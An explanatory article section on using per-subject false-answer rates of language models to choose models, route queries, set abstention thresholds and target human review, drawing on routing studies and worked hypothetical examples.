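A deployer can use results by subject to choose a model, send different queries to different models (routing), decide when a model should abstain, and assign human reviewers. All four decisions depend on how many false answers users will get, which a domain deviation doesn't measure. The hypothetical model from the first section did worse in medicine than its overall ability predicted, yet gave more false answers in law.

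| Decision | Absolute rates it needs | What a relative weakness adds |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one model | Each candidate's rate of false answers, weighted by the deployer's mix of subjects | A way to compare candidates that answered different questions |
| Routing | Each model's rate in each subject | The same |
| Abstaining | The chance that a particular answer is right | A hint as to whether the model lacks knowledge or guesses too readily |
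| Human review | The rate in each subject, weighted by the harm of an error | A hint as to whether the rate will survive an update |

### Choosing one model or several

A hypothetical deployer has 10,000 queries, 2,000 of them about law. Model A gives false answers to 12% of the legal queries and 5% of the others. Model B gives false answers to 8% of the legal queries and 7% of the others.

| | False legal answers | Other false answers | Total | Total if a legal error counts three times |
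|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A for everything | 240 | 400 | 640 | 1,120 |
| Model B for everything | 160 | 560 | 720 | 1,040 |
| B for law, A for the rest | 160 | 400 | 560 | 880 |

Model A makes fewer errors, but model B causes less harm if a false legal answer is three times as harmful as any other error. Using both models is better than using either alone. The deployer can make these comparisons without fitting a curve, provided that both models answered the same questions.

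The weight of 3 comes from *HALF*, a study of bias in which Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) gave medical, legal, recruitment and mental-health uses a weight of 3, education, recommendations and translation a weight of 2, and news summaries and general chatbots a weight of 1. They accept that such weights are subjective, and would move medical translation to the top group. A deployer could weight false answers in the same way.

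### Assigning human reviewers

Suppose the deployer keeps model A, with its 640 false answers, and can pay people to check 2,000 answers. If reviewers catch every false answer they see, checking 2,000 answers at random catches 128 false ones, while checking the 2,000 legal answers catches 240. Now suppose the provider's update moves the weakness to another subject with 2,000 queries. The model still gives 640 false answers, but only 100 of them are legal, so checking the legal answers now catches fewer than checking at random.

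If the weakness stays in law with probability q, legal review catches 240q + 100(1 − q) false answers on average, which is more than 128 whenever q is above 0.2. With five subjects of equal size, a weakness that landed in a random subject after every update would be in law 20% of the time, so even weak persistence between versions makes targeted review worthwhile on average. The deployer could still be unlucky with a particular update.

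Separating subjects that are hard for every model from those where only the deployed model is weak could help. A subject that every model finds hard will probably stay hard for the next version, but an update could remove a weakness specific to this model. The deployer should review legal answers now in either case, but if the weakness is specific to this model, the deployer should check much sooner whether law is still the right subject to review. This prediction is based on how the curve works and needs testing on successive versions.

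### Deciding when to abstain

If a right answer is worth 1 and a false one costs w, answering is better than abstaining when the chance of being right is above

w / (1 + w)

The threshold is 50% when w is 1, 75% when w is 3 and 90% when w is 9. To apply it, the deployer needs a given confidence level to correspond to the same accuracy in every subject. Suppose a model's answers at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time in coding but only 60% in law. A 75% threshold would then let through legal answers that the model should have withheld. To correct this, the deployer needs the model's absolute accuracy in each subject at each level of confidence.

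In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) built a router for tool calls, the commands through which a model operates other software. A small language model reads the query and scores eight candidate models. The router then converts the scores into probabilities so that the same threshold works for all eight. It picks the cheapest candidate above the threshold, and abstains if it estimates that all eight are likely to fail.

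On the test queries, the router abstained 9% of the time, and in about nine out of ten of those cases no candidate had produced a correct call. It made wrong calls on about 13% of queries, compared with 24% for the best single model, GPT-5.3-chat. Correct calls rose only from 75.6% to 78.3%, so most of the reduction in errors came from abstaining rather than from choosing a better model. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the probabilities by model, not by subject, and a wrong tool call is not the same as a false statement of fact. But the result suggests that a deployer worried about confabulation may gain more from a good abstention rule than from routing.

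### Routing with item response theory

An IRT-based router treats each incoming query as a new item. Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *IRT-Router*, trained one on the graded answers of 20 models. Their program uses the text of a query to estimate its difficulty and how strongly it depends on each of 25 abilities. It estimates each model's 25 abilities from a written description of the model. It then combines these estimates with a logistic curve to get each model's chance of success, subtracts a penalty for price, and sends the query to the model with the highest result.

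When set to prioritize performance, this router scored 80.7%, against 77.5% for GPT-4o, at about a thirtieth of the cost. But DeepSeek-Chat, one of the cheapest models in the pool, averaged 81% on the training questions, which came from the same datasets as the test questions, so sending it every query might have worked just as well. Song and colleagues compared their router with always using GPT-4o, always using a small model, and three other routers, but not with always using DeepSeek-Chat or the best model for each dataset.

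Three later studies made fairer comparisons. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) tested routers on eight small models and four benchmarks, using the best model for each benchmark as the baseline. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routers, two of them IRT-based, on five collections of queries. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested routers, none of them IRT-based, on 20 models with about 7 billion parameters each. The table gives average accuracy, with the *LLMRouterBench* figures as quoted in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*.

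| Study | Best single model | Best model per dataset | IRT-based routers | Nearest-neighbour router | Best router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shihab and colleagues | – | 69.9% | 69.3% | 70.0% | 71.9% |
| Lu and colleagues | – | – | 72.4% and 73.6% | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Li and colleagues | 68.0% | 73.1% | – | – | 71.9% |

A nearest-neighbour router finds the graded questions most similar to a new query and picks the model that did best on them. In effect, it compares models by raw accuracy within a very small domain, which it selects automatically for each query. The IRT-based routers did not beat it in either of the two studies that tested both. They also did not beat choosing the best model for each benchmark in the one study that made that comparison.

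These comparisons have some weaknesses. Shihab and colleagues used 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, so the 0.6-point gap between the IRT-based router and the baseline represents only a few answers. They also adapted the published methods to their own set-up instead of running the original systems. The 73.1% in the last row is slightly inflated because it comes from choosing the best model for each dataset after seeing the test results. A baseline of this kind also has to know which dataset a query belongs to, whereas a router needs only the query. This gives the router an advantage in a general assistant, but not in a product that only handles legal questions.

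Li and colleagues suggest that much of what routers gain may come from recognising the broad domain, such as mathematics or code. In their published scores for 20 models of similar size, choosing a model by subject helped much more with code than with facts. Qwen3-8B has the highest average score. Replacing it with the best model for each dataset would add 21 percentage points on one set of short programming problems and 15 on another. It would add an average of only 1.8 points on the four sets that Li and colleagues class as knowledge, which cover general subjects, graduate-level science, finance and medicine.

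Price can still make the choice worthwhile. In a second pool of larger models, GPT-5 had the best average accuracy. But on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it answered 47.9% correctly for about $57, while Qwen3-235B answered 53.8% correctly for 20 cents. This comparison requires only raw accuracy and cost, but a deployer would also have to count the false answers before switching.

*SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to routing by failure map. It used a language model to list the skills that each of 9,523 questions requires, grouped the results into 100 skills, and estimated 3,811 models' mastery of each skill with a cognitive diagnosis model, a relative of IRT. Retraining the diagnosis model from different random starts barely changed the skill profiles (average correlation 0.96). A router using the profiles matched the strongest single model at 25% of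 its cost, and beat it by 3.7 points at 37% of its cost. That is a weaker baseline than choosing the best model for each skill by raw accuracy. The questions also test mathematics, reasoning, science and following instructions more than recall of facts in law or medicine.

Lu and colleagues found that even the best routers scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a hypothetical router that always picks a model with the right answer when there is one. They attribute the gap to routers learning which models are strong overall instead of which will succeed on a particular question. Giving eight routers over ten times as much training data, a larger text encoder and full fine-tuning raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

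On multiple-choice questions, though, the imaginary router can overstate how much routing could help. If eight models guessed blindly and independently among four options, at least one would be right 90% of the time. In tests by Shihab and colleagues, at least one of the eight models was right on 91% of the MMLU questions. Much of the apparent room for improvement on MMLU could therefore be luck, which no router can predict.

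### From benchmark questions to users' questions

These routing studies use benchmark questions, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are shorter and less varied than what users ask. Error rates can differ greatly even within one subject. For example, a model that never abstains and has an ability of 0.5 in law would give false answers to 73% of benchmark questions with a difficulty of 1.5 and a discrimination of 1. If users' questions were easier, with a difficulty of −1.5 and the same discrimination, it would give false answers to 12% of them.

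An item response curve could make that conversion if the deployer knew how difficult the users' questions were. The deployer could measure difficulty by putting the questions to several models and grading their answers, but that would already provide the raw error rates. The deployer could instead predict difficulty from the text of each question. Arda and colleagues' program does this, but it is less accurate on new questions. Given one right and one wrong answer, it predicted a higher chance of success for the right one 82% of the time on questions it had trained on, and 72% of the time on new ones.

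Search tools can change which subject a model is weakest in, as they did for Claude Opus 4.5 in the tests by Fan and colleagues. A deployer who gave the model search but used the results without search to decide where to assign reviewers would have assigned them to the wrong subject.

Search also changes what reviewers need to check. On research questions, it cut the share of claims with a wrong or invented reference from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, and from 39% to 7% for Opus. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell proportionally less, from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2 and from 84% to 30% for Opus. A reviewer who only checks that the source exists will therefore miss most of the remaining errors.

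AA-Omniscience allows no tools, so its results apply most directly to models that answer from memory. Jackson and colleagues argue that memory still matters with search, because a model has to understand the context and acronyms in a question to search for the right thing. They also point out that a model with little knowledge can suit a system with search if it recognises what it doesn't know. In such a system, an abstention can trigger a search. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly but gave false answers to just 26% of the rest.

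The effect of longer conversations on error rates varies by subject. In Fan and colleagues' tests, error rates rose in later turns in the subjects that required citations, apparently because models built on their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in first answers reappeared later. In coding, the error rate fell in later turns because follow-up questions tended to be about narrower problems. The reasoning setting also matters. GPT-5.2's error rate on legal questions was 46% with reasoning off and 26% with reasoning set to high, a larger gap than between many pairs of models.

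### A test set from the deployer's own queries

A small test on real queries avoids most of these problems. The deployer draws a random sample of queries from each subject, runs them with the same prompt, search tools and settings that users get, and has experts grade the answers. The deployer should keep the questions and grades so that it can test a rival model or the next version on the same questions.

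In the invented case, 250 legal answers and 250 others would be enough to detect the gap between 12% and 5% about four times in five. Comparing all five subjects would take about 1,250 answers. These samples are small compared with a benchmark because the deployer wants to find large differences in a few subjects, not map 42 topics.

Grading takes the most time, and how much depends on the length of the answers. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check ten responses to research questions, with about 120 claims between them. This took around ten hours because the annotators first had to understand the papers cited. At that rate, 500 responses would take about 500 hours. If each answer were a single fact that an expert could check in three minutes, 500 would take 25 hours.

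The test can quickly prove worth the effort. Checking 500 answers takes a quarter of the effort of checking the 2,000 that the deployer already reviews. Spending that effort on more random review would catch about 32 extra false answers. Knowing that law is the weak subject raises the number caught from 128 to 240, a gain of 112 for every 10,000 queries until the weakness shifts to another subject.

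An automatic grader is cheaper but may be too inaccurate. Fan and colleagues' grader agreed with people on 88% of judgements about whether a source supported a claim, while the two people agreed with each other on 92.5%. A grader that is wrong about 12% of claims can't reliably measure a false-answer rate of 5%. It could flag suspicious answers for an expert to check, as long as the expert also checks a random sample of the answers it didn't flag.

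The deployer needs to refresh the test set as users' questions and the model change, and can do so during routine review. Of the 2,000 checks, it could spend 1,600 on legal answers and 100 on a random sample from each of the other four subjects. While law is the weak subject, this catches 212 false answers, compared with 240 if every check went to law. If another subject becomes the weak one, its sample will contain about 12 false answers instead of the usual 5, a count that chance would produce less than once in a hundred samples. The deployer can then move its reviewers to that subject before the next 10,000 queries.
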